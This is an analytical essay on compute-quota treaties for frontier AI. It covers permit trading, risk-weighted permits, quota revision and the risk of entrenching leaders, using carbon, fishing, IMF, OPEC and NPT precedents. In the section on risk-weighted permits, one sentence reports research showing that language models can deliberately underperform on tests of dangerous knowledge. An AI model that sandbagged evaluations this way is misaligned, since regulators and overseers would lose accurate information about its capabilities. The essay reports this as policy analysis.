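Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, notes that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. Recessions and renewable energy subsidies caused some of that fall, so the figure overstates what trading achieved. The recovery in price is better evidence that regulators can repair a market by tightening the supply of permits. A near-zero price in a compute market would also be a useful warning that the cap was too loose to restrict anyone.

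The Kyoto Protocol let richer countries trade parts of their national emission targets. Russia and Ukraine had targets equal to their 1990 emissions, but their actual emissions were already far below that level because their economies had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2012 Russia, Ukraine and other countries had built up unused permits for around 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a third of a year's worldwide emissions.

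A country could have met its target by buying these permits without anyone cutting emissions. Some buyers therefore asked sellers to spend the money on environmental projects, and Estonia used part of the proceeds to buy electric cars. Sellers' promises to spend the money this way were hard to enforce. In 2010, Ukraine's new government accused its predecessor of spending the proceeds on pensions. In 2012, the European Union, Japan and several other buyers said they would not buy permits left over from the protocol's first period.

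The same thing could happen with compute if quotas were based on population or on holdings before an economic collapse. The effect would depend on how much of the quota negotiators expected countries to use when they set the cap. Suppose they set it at 100 units. If they expected countries to use all 100, trade in unused quota would not raise use above what they had planned. If they expected 20 units to stay idle, trade could raise use from 80 units to 100, a quarter more than they had planned.

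Iceland's fishing quotas show what trade can do over decades. In 1984 the government gave boat owners shares of the cod catch based on their catches in the previous few years, and from 1991 owners could trade them freely. The fleet shrank and became more profitable. The ten largest companies' share of the quota rose from roughly a quarter in the early 1990s to about half by the mid-2010s.

Some fishing villages lost most of their work when a local owner sold their quota. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee sided with two Icelandic fishermen who had fished without a quota. The committee objected that the original owners could sell or lease rights they had received free, while newcomers had to pay those owners to fish.

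Iceland limits any one company to 12% of the total fishing quota. But for many years the law combined two companies' holdings only if one controlled the other, so Samherji could own about a third of another large quota holder, Síldarvinnslan, without their quotas being counted together. An AI company could get around a limit on permits in the same way, by buying stakes in smaller developers. Trade can also concentrate permits even when companies stay within the limit. Under Iceland's 12% limit, nine companies with just over 11% each could own the entire quota.

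### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes permits that would make developers pay more for dangerous work. A regulator would identify high-stakes training runs by the amount of compute they use and signs of what the model can do, and would cap the total compute for those runs. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A developer with multiplier m would need m × x permits for a run that uses x units of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating, and income from permit auctions could pay for evaluators in countries that have none.

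Suppose two developers each plan a run that needs 20,000 chips for a year, and a permit for one chip costs $1,000. The safer developer has a multiplier of 0.8 and pays $16 million. The other has a multiplier of 1.5 and pays $30 million, so it would be willing to spend up to $14 million on safeguards that lowered its multiplier to 0.8.

The developer would also be willing to spend up to $14 million on appearing safer. If evaluators put developers in the wrong group with probability e, the expected reward for actually being safe falls to (1 − 2e) × $14 million. An error rate of 30% would reduce it to $5.6 million. At that error rate, an unsafe developer that could try three independent evaluators and keep the best result would have about a two-in-three chance of getting the lower multiplier.

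Evaluators would struggle to keep their error rate low. A regulator has to set the number of permits before a run, when the model's abilities are still hard to predict. Tests of a finished model can also mislead. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing well on ordinary ones. The regulator could charge the higher rate first and refund part of it after testing. This would ease the timing problem but give the developer more reason to influence the tests.

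Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split their runs to avoid the threshold. He compares the multipliers to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans. Banks using their own models calculated very different risks for the same loans. In 2017 international regulators agreed that a bank's models could not reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard method would give. Weights worked better in the market for CFC permits because chemists could measure how much each chemical damaged the ozone layer, and nobody has a comparable measure for AI models.

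Risk weights would cause a further problem if states applied them to national quotas. With an average multiplier of 0.8, a cap of 100 permits would allow 125 units of compute. If Chinese evaluators applied an average multiplier of 0.8 and American evaluators 1.2, China's quota of 13.5 would allow 16.9 units and the American quota of 43.5 would allow 36.3, reducing the American lead from 3.2:1 to 2.1:1. Each government would therefore want lenient evaluators. Christoph suggests that countries recognise each other's audits, which would make it easier for developers to look for the most lenient evaluators.

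Evaluations could still support a modest surcharge within one country. The multiplier would never fall below one, so the physical limit on chips would hold. The multiplier would depend mainly on things an inspector can check, such as whether a developer protects its models from theft.

### Ways to limit trade

Governments could allow some trade and restrict the rest. Inside a country, a limit on holdings may be enough, but trade between states needs rules that protect countries outside the deal.

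| Limit on trade | Closest precedent | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum holding | Iceland's 12% limit | One buyer collecting most permits | Partly owned companies |
| Leases without sale | Montreal Protocol transfers | Permanent loss of a quota | The tenant may refuse to stop |
| Approval of each transfer | CFE notification and consultation | Sales that upset the balance | Political vetoes |
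| One-way trade | RECLAIM's zones | Large holders growing larger | Blocks some useful trades |
| Limits on saving permits | Nitrogen oxide market in the north-eastern US | Sudden surges | Larger swings in price |

A limit on holdings would be more useful for companies than for states. The United States would exceed a 25% limit under most of the formulas discussed earlier, so negotiators would have to set its limit above its starting quota. They could let each state buy up to 10% more than it first received. The American limit would then be 47.9 units and the Chinese limit 14.9, and the ratio of American to Chinese holdings would stay at 3.2:1 if both bought as much as they could.

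Collinge and Oates (1982), in *Efficiency in pollution control in the short and long runs*, proposed renting out pollution permits. As with the reserved shares, leasing a national quota would earn a country money but could shift the balance of power while the lease lasted. The owner would also have to get the quota back. If India leased five units to the United States, American companies would have to switch off about a million chips when the lease ended. The risk of not getting the quota back would be smaller if the chips were in India.

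Approval would protect third parties best if the treaty body followed a published test. For example, it could approve any transfer that changed the ratio between the American and Chinese quotas by less than 5%. If the American quota were 43.5 units and the Chinese quota 13.5, the United States could buy about 2.2 units and China about 0.7. The body would have to add up all transfers over several years, or a buyer could pass the test repeatedly with small purchases. An unlimited veto would be simpler, but a rival could use it to extract concessions on unrelated matters.

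The treaty body should also check that a seller has switched off its chips before the buyer uses the permits. In an American market for lead in petrol during the 1980s, refineries sold credits before officials had verified them, and some turned out to be invalid. Hahn and Stavins report that investigating sellers made the market 10–20% less cost-effective.

RECLAIM used one-way trade. Companies near the coast could not buy permits from companies inland, because coastal pollution blows inland. For compute, the treaty could let permits move only from a larger holder to a smaller one. In the two-company example, if A started with all 100 permits, this rule would allow the sales that lead to 70/30. If each company started with 50, neither would be the larger holder, so the rule would block all trade and lose the $400 gain. That loss might be acceptable between states, but a company could get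 around the rule by buying through a small subsidiary.

Saved permits are most dangerous when they cover use rather than ownership. A company with permits to run 10,000 chips a year could save them for four years and run 50,000 chips in the fifth, which might be enough for a training run nobody expected. In the nitrogen oxide market, regulators discouraged such surges by counting some saved allowances at half value once total savings passed 10% of the yearly limit. Restrictions on saving can also be too strict. RECLAIM restricted saving, and when California's electricity crisis pushed up demand for permits in 2000, companies had few in reserve. The price rose so sharply that regulators took power stations out of the market.

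## Revising the quotas and letting them expire

Trade moves quotas between holders but does not change the rule that set them. Quotas that suited every government when it signed the treaty could look absurd ten years later. The treaty therefore needs a way to revise them and a rule for what happens if the parties can't agree.

### Why a fixed quota goes out of date

Chips wear out, and their replacements are usually better. Measuring quotas in H100-equivalents accounts for most of the improvement, but not for gains in memory bandwidth.

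Economies also grow at different rates. Suppose India's economy grows by 6.5% a year for ten years, the American economy by 2% and the world economy by 3%. India's share of world GDP would rise from 4% to 5.6%, and the American share would fall from 26% to 23.6%. But under the 50/25/25 formula, India would gain only 0.4 units and the United States would lose 0.6.

Better algorithms matter far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of two to six each year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a factor of about three, based on the falling prices of openly available models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

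If training efficiency triples every year, it rises 27-fold in three years. India could then use its quota of 6.5 units for training that would take 176 units today, more than the whole world holds in the example. The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of only 1.6-fold a year, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute that published the November 2025 draft agreement, gives a figure as high as 60-fold.

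| Yearly gain | Gain after three years | What 6.5 units could do, in today's units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4 | 27 |
| 2 | 8 | 52 |
| 3 | 27 | 176 |
| 6 | 216 | 1,404 |
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.4 million |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the amount of data and model size fixed. MIRI measures how little compute later models need to match an earlier model's ability, and weights its results subjectively. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

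A cap might also slow the gains. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes in method that help more as training runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. Under a strict cap, this favours the lower estimates. But Epoch AI thinks much of the progress may come from better data, which a limit on chips would not prevent.

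Negotiators would struggle to offset these gains by cutting quotas. Even if they stopped all chip production, 25 of the 100 units would still be working after three years. At Gundlach's rate, those 25 units could do about as much training as 100 can today. If the gains were threefold each year, they could do as much as 675 units can today.

Uneven progress in algorithms would also change the balance between countries. Suppose American algorithms improve threefold a year and Chinese ones only twofold. After three years, quotas of 43.5 and 13.5 units, a ratio of 3.2:1, would have the effect of an 11:1 ratio. If the rates were reversed, the two countries would be almost equal.

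### Four ways to revise

The main difference between the methods is what happens when the parties disagree:

| Method | If the parties disagree | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | The limits lapse | EU coastal fishing rights |
| Scheduled review by vote | The old quotas continue | IMF |
| Recalculation from a formula | The formula decides | OPEC's planned baselines |
| Trigger tied to an event | A change agreed in advance takes effect | Naval escalator clauses |

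The Montreal Protocol combines a schedule, expert evidence and a vote.

### Expiry dates and European fish

Shares with no expiry date can last for decades. European Union ministers set the total catch for most fish stocks every year, but they divide it among countries using percentages that governments agreed on in 1983, based largely on catches from 1973 to 1978. The original rules provided for a review after about ten years, but ministers kept the percentages then and again in the reforms of 2002 and 2013.

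Fixed shares spare ministers a yearly argument over percentages, but they don't adjust when fish move, as fish have since the 1970s. As hake spread through the North Sea, boats from countries with little hake quota there risked using it up and having to stop fishing for other species. Britain had 9% of the cod quota in the English Channel and France had 84%. British fishermen's anger over such shares contributed to the campaign to leave the EU.

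One European fishing rule does have an expiry date. It lets governments reserve most fishing within 12 nautical miles of their coasts for local boats, as an exception to equal access. It was due to expire in 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, but governments renewed it each time because they did not want to open their coastal waters to everyone.

An expiry date encourages the parties to negotiate new quotas only if they all dislike what would follow without them. When the Washington Naval Treaty's limits lapsed in 1936, two years after Japan gave notice, no new ratio replaced them. If compute quotas lapsed, the United States could outbuild everyone, so it would have less need of a new deal. A safer rule would keep the old quotas in force but shrink them by 5% a year until the parties agreed on new ones. In the first year, the United States would lose about 2.2 units and China 0.7.

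### IMF reviews and the American veto

The IMF reviews its members' quotas at least every five years. Any change needs 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block a change alone. In 2010 members agreed to double the quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share towards emerging economies. The US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.

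The review after that ended with no increase. The 16th review, which finished in 2023, raised every member's quota by 50% and left voting shares unchanged, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Japan still has a slightly larger share than China, whose economy is more than four times as big. Even this increase had not taken effect by April 2026, Fitzgerald reported in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (2026), and was awaiting approval by the US Congress.

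That month, members agreed on principles for future quota and governance reform, but they have still not agreed on new shares. Ekeghe (2026), in *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process*, treats the promise of an open contest for managing director as the important part of the principles.

Equal percentage increases are easy to agree on because no country's share falls, but they widen the absolute gaps between quotas. If negotiators raised the compute cap from 100 units to 150 by increasing every quota by 50%, the American quota would rise from 43.5 to 65.25 and the Chinese quota from 13.5 to 20.25. The difference between them would grow from 30 units to 45.

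### OPEC's attempt to measure capacity

OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, limits output together with Russia and other allies under an arrangement known as OPEC+. Ministers set each member's quota by applying a cut to its baseline. With a 10% cut, a baseline of four million barrels a day gives a quota of 3.6 million, and a baseline of five million gives 4.5 million.

*OPEC+ Adopts Plan for 2027 Baselines Ahead of July Output Hike Talks* (Lawler, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OPEC+ members such as Iraq and the United Arab Emirates had expanded their capacity and wanted higher quotas, while some African members had lost capacity. Angola, one of the members that had lost capacity, wanted a 2024 target of 1.18 million barrels a day and left the group after ministers gave it 1.11 million.

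In November 2025, OPEC+ approved a common method for setting production baselines from 2027. It measures the output a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance. The Saudi energy minister called it the "most transparent" way of deciding production levels, according to Choukeir and Abdallah (2025), in *OPEC+ meeting's outcome a turning point, Saudi energy minister says*.

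The pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that an American consultancy assessed most OPEC+ members, other assessors covered Russia and Venezuela, and Iran used its own data. Iraq rejected its result of 4.92 million barrels a day as too low. In November 2026, ministers accepted the assessments as a reference but allowed further talks with the consultants until March 2027. They also postponed the decision on quotas until June. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) reports that OPEC+ did not publish the national results.

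Members were arguing over quotas that many of them could not fill. Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027* (2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy Rystad that the 17 countries with quotas would together produce about two million barrels a day less than their targets. A higher baseline could still become valuable once a country had repaired its oilfields or developed new ones.

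A compute formula could cause a different problem if each round of quotas became an input to the next. Suppose the parties recalculate the 50/25/25 formula every few years, population and GDP shares stay constant, and each party holds exactly its last quota. The American quota would fall from 43.5 units to 29.25, then to about 22, and eventually approach 15. China's would rise from 13.5 to 15.25, then to about 16, and approach 17. China would end up with the larger quota even though the weights never changed. To prevent this, negotiators could keep using the original holdings and update only population and GDP.

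### Adjusting limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the four main cases. Expert panels report on the science and technology at least every four years, and countries can then adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party after six months, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

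In 1987, richer countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of ozone loss grew, they agreed in 1990 to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. These changes were easier because chemical companies had begun to sell substitutes, and because the parties were cutting everyone's limits rather than moving shares from one country to another. Compute negotiators could likewise find it easier to revise the cap than the shares.

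A true trigger changes the limits without a new vote. The 1930 London naval treaty let a party exceed its limits if it decided that warship building by a country outside the treaty threatened its security. The other parties could then raise their own limits in proportion. In 1938, Britain, the United States and France used a similar clause in a later treaty to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

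The naval triggers only loosened limits, but a compute treaty could include a trigger that tightens them after a breakthrough in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. After a jump like that, a scheduled review could come too late. The treaty body could test new models regularly and lower the cap by an agreed amount when the results passed a set level. But governments would argue over the tests, and a country that expected to lose from them might hide its best methods.

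### Building for the next review

Promising a review gives countries a reason to build more capacity so they can claim larger quotas. After its assessment, Nigeria said it would expand further and wanted later reviews to take account of its progress towards three million barrels a day, according to Financial Watch's *OPEC Assesses Nigeria's Oil Capacity Above Current Quota* (2026). That target is twice its present quota.

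A country that is refused a larger quota may leave the quota system. The National's *No more quotas* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates raised its oil production capacity by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, under a $150 billion spending plan. Its quota was only 3.4 million, and it had argued that its investment should earn it a higher baseline, according to The Whistler's *UAE Announces Withdrawal From OPEC, OPEC+* (2026). In late April 2026 it announced that it would leave OPEC on 1 May.

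The quota was probably not the only reason the UAE left OPEC. Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026) quotes a Wood Mackenzie analyst who also blamed growing political tension with Saudi Arabia. The departure had little immediate effect on the market because the Iran war had disrupted Gulf exports.

Spare capacity would be more dangerous in a compute treaty than it is in oil. A country that could not add chips under the cap might build power stations, empty data centres and chip factories to support its claim to a larger quota, and these would also help it break out of the treaty. Partly to reduce this risk, Scher and colleagues would require the Executive Council's agreement before anyone transferred chipmaking equipment.

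Negotiators could reduce the incentive to build spare capacity by ignoring it in quota reviews and basing them on population and GDP, which a government cannot easily inflate. They could also limit how much any share can change in one review. A government that had invested heavily would still feel cheated, but it would have known the rule before it spent the money.

### Who could change the limits under the 2025 draft

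Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council can change limits only by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree. A technical body can propose changes to training thresholds and other technical rules, but either Council member can veto them.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not extend this power to the production limit.

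All parties would attend a review conference after three years and every three years after that. India could recommend an amendment, but only the Council could adopt one.

The consensus rule makes limits hard to loosen, as Scher and colleagues intended, but also hard to tighten. A fixed limit allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. A cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to avoid monitoring, would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improved 27-fold before the first review conference, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

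Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. A further safeguard would be to lower the thresholds by a set percentage each year unless both Council members voted against it. World Trade Organization members similarly adopt dispute rulings unless they all agree to reject them.

### Notice periods and surplus chips

The draft agreement has no end date. A state may leave with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the United Arab Emirates gave only a few days' notice that it was leaving OPEC.

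During the 12-month notice period, the departing state would have to disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or move them to places under Council-approved control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. The United States might be reluctant to sign because it would have far more to surrender than China. A government planning a breakout could also refuse to give up its chips. The notice period would then give other states time to respond, but only if that government announced its departure instead of cheating in secret.

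Chips can also become surplus when a review cuts a country's quota. If the American quota fell from 43.5 units to 40, owners could make the cut in about four months by not replacing chips that wore out. To cut faster, the government could buy the surplus chips. At 2025 prices for H100s, 3.5 units would cost about $22 billion.

Under the draft, surplus chips, like broken ones, count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and owners need permission to salvage or resell their parts. This rule matters most if the quotas might expire, because owners could start using stored chips again the day after the quotas end. Destroying surplus chips, or moving them to a country with room in its quota, would be safer than letting owners store them.

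## Testing whether an allocation entrenches today's leaders

An allocation entrenches the leaders if their shares persist because of the rules and would have fallen without them. If the United States still held 72 of the 100 illustrative units after ten years, the treaty might have had nothing to do with it, because American companies might have kept their lead anyway. Entrenchment is therefore the gap between two numbers:

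entrenchment = leader's share under the treaty − leader's share without it

Nobody can observe the second number once a treaty is in force. Negotiators could commission several independent forecasts before signing, publish them, and compare them with the actual shares ten years later. Three tests would help them judge a proposed treaty in advance:

- **Share:** how much of the world's compute would the leader hold after ten years?
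- **Entry:** what would a newcomer have to pay, and how long would it wait, to reach a useful scale?
- **Veto:** who can block a change in the shares, and which shares apply in the meantime?

### The leader's share after ten years

This table applies the share test to three rules, giving each country's percentage of the world total.

| Rule | US, year 5 | US, year 10 | China, year 10 | India, year 10 |
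|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportional shares | 72 | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Equal yearly steps to population shares | 38 | 4 | 17 | 18 |
| Stock grows 10% a year, new units go by population | 46 | 30 | 14 | 12 |

The projections assume that every country fills its quota, that nobody trades, cheats or leaves, and that population shares stay constant. The total stays at 100 units under the first two rules. Under all three, owners may replace worn-out chips within their country's quota.

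Under the growth rule, a country with a starting share h and a population share p has the following share after t years, if the stock grows at rate g:

p + (h − p)/(1 + g)ᵗ

For the United States, that is 4 + 68/1.1¹⁰, or about 30%. American holdings would still rise from 72 units to 78, so the United States might accept this rule more readily than the yearly steps. But the result depends on how fast the stock grows. At 2% a year, the United States would still have 60% after ten years, and at 25% it would have 11%. A tighter cap therefore preserves the lead for longer. If replacement chips also went by population, the lead would be gone in four years, when the last of the original chips wore out.

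The bargaining example used three forecasts of a race without a treaty, in which the United States ended up with about 79, 72 or 52 units. If the American share would have fallen to 52% by year ten without a treaty, fixed shares would entrench the United States by 20 percentage points. If it would have risen to 79%, fixed shares would leave the United States seven points below that forecast. Under the other two rules, the American share ends up below all three forecasts.

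### What a newcomer would have to pay

If a useful cluster needs 100,000 H100s, the chips would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices. Permits at the illustrative price of $1,000 per chip per year would add $400 million over four years, or 13%. At $10,000 per chip per year, they would add $4 billion, more than the cost of the chips. A company in a country with a reserved quota of 10,100 chips could not build the cluster at any price, so the entry test has to cover whether a company is allowed enough chips as well as whether it can afford them.

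Waiting for approval is also expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. If the treaty body took a year to approve a newcomer's site, the delay could cost more than four years of permits at $1,000 a chip.

A test should compare these costs with the cost of catching up without a cap, which may be even higher. In 2024 Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which almost no company could afford. If negotiators capped the world's stock at roughly today's 20 million chips, nobody could assemble a cluster that large. A cap could therefore reduce the total cost of matching the leader, even if each chip became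 more expensive for a newcomer.

### Who can block a change

A veto entrenches the leader only if the existing rules favour it. Suppose the United States can block any amendment to the treaty, as it can block changes to IMF quotas. If the treaty fixes shares at today's levels, the United States can use its veto to keep them there. If the treaty instead moves shares in equal yearly steps towards each country's share of population, the United States can't use its veto to stop those steps, and India could use a veto of its own to block any amendment that would.

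Countries that want a larger share later should therefore get the schedule into the original agreement, while the leaders still need their signatures. A promise to discuss shares at a future conference is worth much less.

### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main precedent for a treaty that gives the leaders a separate status. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. China qualified because it had tested a bomb in 1964, but India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it never has.

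In return, the treaty offers members without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the promise includes no deadline or numerical targets.

The NPT fails the veto test because an amendment needs the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers. Members also gave up a source of leverage in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely instead of for another fixed period. It fails the entry test too, since no member can lawfully become a sixth nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

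The share test is harder to interpret. Estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, imply that the five hold about 95% of the world's nuclear warheads. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Even if ten more states had built 100 warheads each, the five would still hold about 88%. The treaty probably entrenched the five countries' status much more than it entrenched their share of warheads.

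Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can say that its purpose was to limit the number of nuclear powers, because each additional one makes nuclear war more likely. Sponsors of a compute treaty could say the same about countries able to train dangerous AI systems. That argument would justify keeping some countries out of dangerous work, but it would not justify giving the leaders most of the chips for ordinary work.

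The disarmament record is mixed. The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that there were 12,187 in January 2026. Most of the fall followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, but the NPT's two classes of states stayed the same throughout. In the year to January 2026, the number of warheads available for use rose by about 130 to 9,745. But the total fell slightly, largely because the United States and Russia dismantled retired weapons, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. SIPRI (2026) concludes that states are relying more on nuclear weapons, reversing decades of efforts to reduce them.

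The members' review conferences have not stopped this. They last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without one. Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START, which expired in February 2026. A campaigner for abolishing nuclear weapons blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for the failure.

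However, the conference probably did not fail over disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) says the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. The warhead counts are therefore better evidence of a broken promise than the failed conferences are.

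Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A country could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency found that it regulated AI safely. A country that failed could qualify later by changing its rules. Under the NPT, India cannot qualify as a nuclear-weapon state because it first tested a nuclear device too late. Belfield accepts that critics might still see an unfair divide, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia could resent it. Exporting countries would also have great power over everyone else, because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile.

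### Whether a cap protects the leaders

A cap protects incumbents by limiting how many chips their competitors can buy, and it makes the incumbents' existing chips more valuable. If American owners received free permits for all 72 units, those permits would be worth about $14.5 billion a year at the illustrative price. The owners would then have good reason to lobby against any change, and Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies could capture the regulators who control compute.

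Sastry and colleagues doubt that chipmakers would gain from a cap. In theory, producers benefit from limits on output because scarcity raises prices, but chipmakers already have considerable power over prices and would sell fewer chips. Nvidia might therefore oppose a cap that some of its largest customers came to like.

The opposing argument is that those customers are already behind without a cap. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. A lead can also reinforce itself, because better models bring in more customers and money and help developers build the next models. Limiting the leaders would interrupt this and give others time to catch up.

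Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to stay ahead, call the American lead fragile. The United States is short of grid connections, and local opposition to data centres is growing. They rank ten countries by how attractive they are for data centres, and a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, although it still makes few advanced chips.

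Over the next few years, the American lead over China is more likely to persist or grow than to collapse, and even fixed shares might not entrench it. A ten-year forecast is much less certain, and a treaty that fixed shares permanently would rest on the assumption that China never solves its chip problem.

### Leads that chip quotas leave in place

Even equal quotas would not make countries or companies equal. A developer that trained a large model before the treaty might keep using it while newcomers were forbidden to train one as large. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, nobody could lawfully repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3. Growiec and colleagues note that developers can copy AI software almost instantly onto their available hardware, which favours a few winners. Quotas would limit the number of copies a company could run but not their quality.

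Established companies also have records of how millions of people use their products, which a newcomer with the same number of chips would lack. These companies know which training methods failed, and they publish little of this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect large computing sites to attract researchers, whose discoveries then justify more investment. A country whose quota rose slowly could lose its best engineers before the chips arrived.

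A lead in chip factories might last the longest. Sastry and colleagues expect a limit on chip output to discourage investment in new factories. Existing factories would then face fewer new competitors. If the parties later raised the cap, the extra chips might take several years to appear and would come from the same few places.

### Separating states from firms

A treaty can reduce the share of compute located in a country without reducing the share its companies own. Suppose the American quota has fallen to 38 of the world's 100 units by year five, and American companies own all of it and half of the 62 units elsewhere. They would own 69% of the world's compute, close to the 71% that five of them own today, even though the American lead by location would have nearly halved.

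Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would still be largely foreign-operated, and that the models running on it would need regular updates from abroad. Kenya could gain something from hosting the site by taxing it and requiring a local partner. In Growiec and colleagues' model, income from foreign-owned machines also leaves the country unless the host taxes it.

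The reverse can happen too. The United States could keep all 72 units while new American companies displaced the old ones. Different kinds of entrenchment therefore need different remedies:

| What persists | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A state's share | Compare its share with the forecasts made at signing | Scheduled steps towards population or GDP shares |
| A state's veto over shares | Ask which shares apply if talks fail | Steps that continue unless the parties agree to stop them |
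| A firm's share of a national quota | Track the largest holders and the price of entry | Regular auctions, holding limits and permits set aside for newcomers |
| A firm's share of world compute | Add up holdings by ultimate parent | A worldwide holding limit |
| Exclusive use of older models | Compare them with what newcomers may train | The same limits for old models, or supervised access to them |
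| Control of chip supply | Track refused licences and late deliveries | Supply guarantees written into the treaty |

Remedies for firms have to prevent old rights from renewing by default, as airport slots do, and prevent trade from concentrating permits among a few holders, as it did with Iceland's fishing quotas. Sastry and colleagues describe a stronger intervention, a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most of the newest chips at market prices, then resell them or rent out time on them. The reserve could favour newcomers, but it might also give its member governments too much power. If the United States ran it, the reserve would strengthen the leading state even if it reduced concentration among firms.

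A remedy for concentration among states can worsen concentration among firms. If the American quota fell and officials sold the remaining permits to the highest bidders, smaller companies would probably drop out first. A national holding limit would help, but a large company could avoid it by expanding abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If the world total were 100 units and the American quota were 38, a 25% national limit would allow Google 9.5 units in the United States. Google could keep its other 15.5 by placing them under other countries' quotas, unless the treaty also limited its worldwide total.
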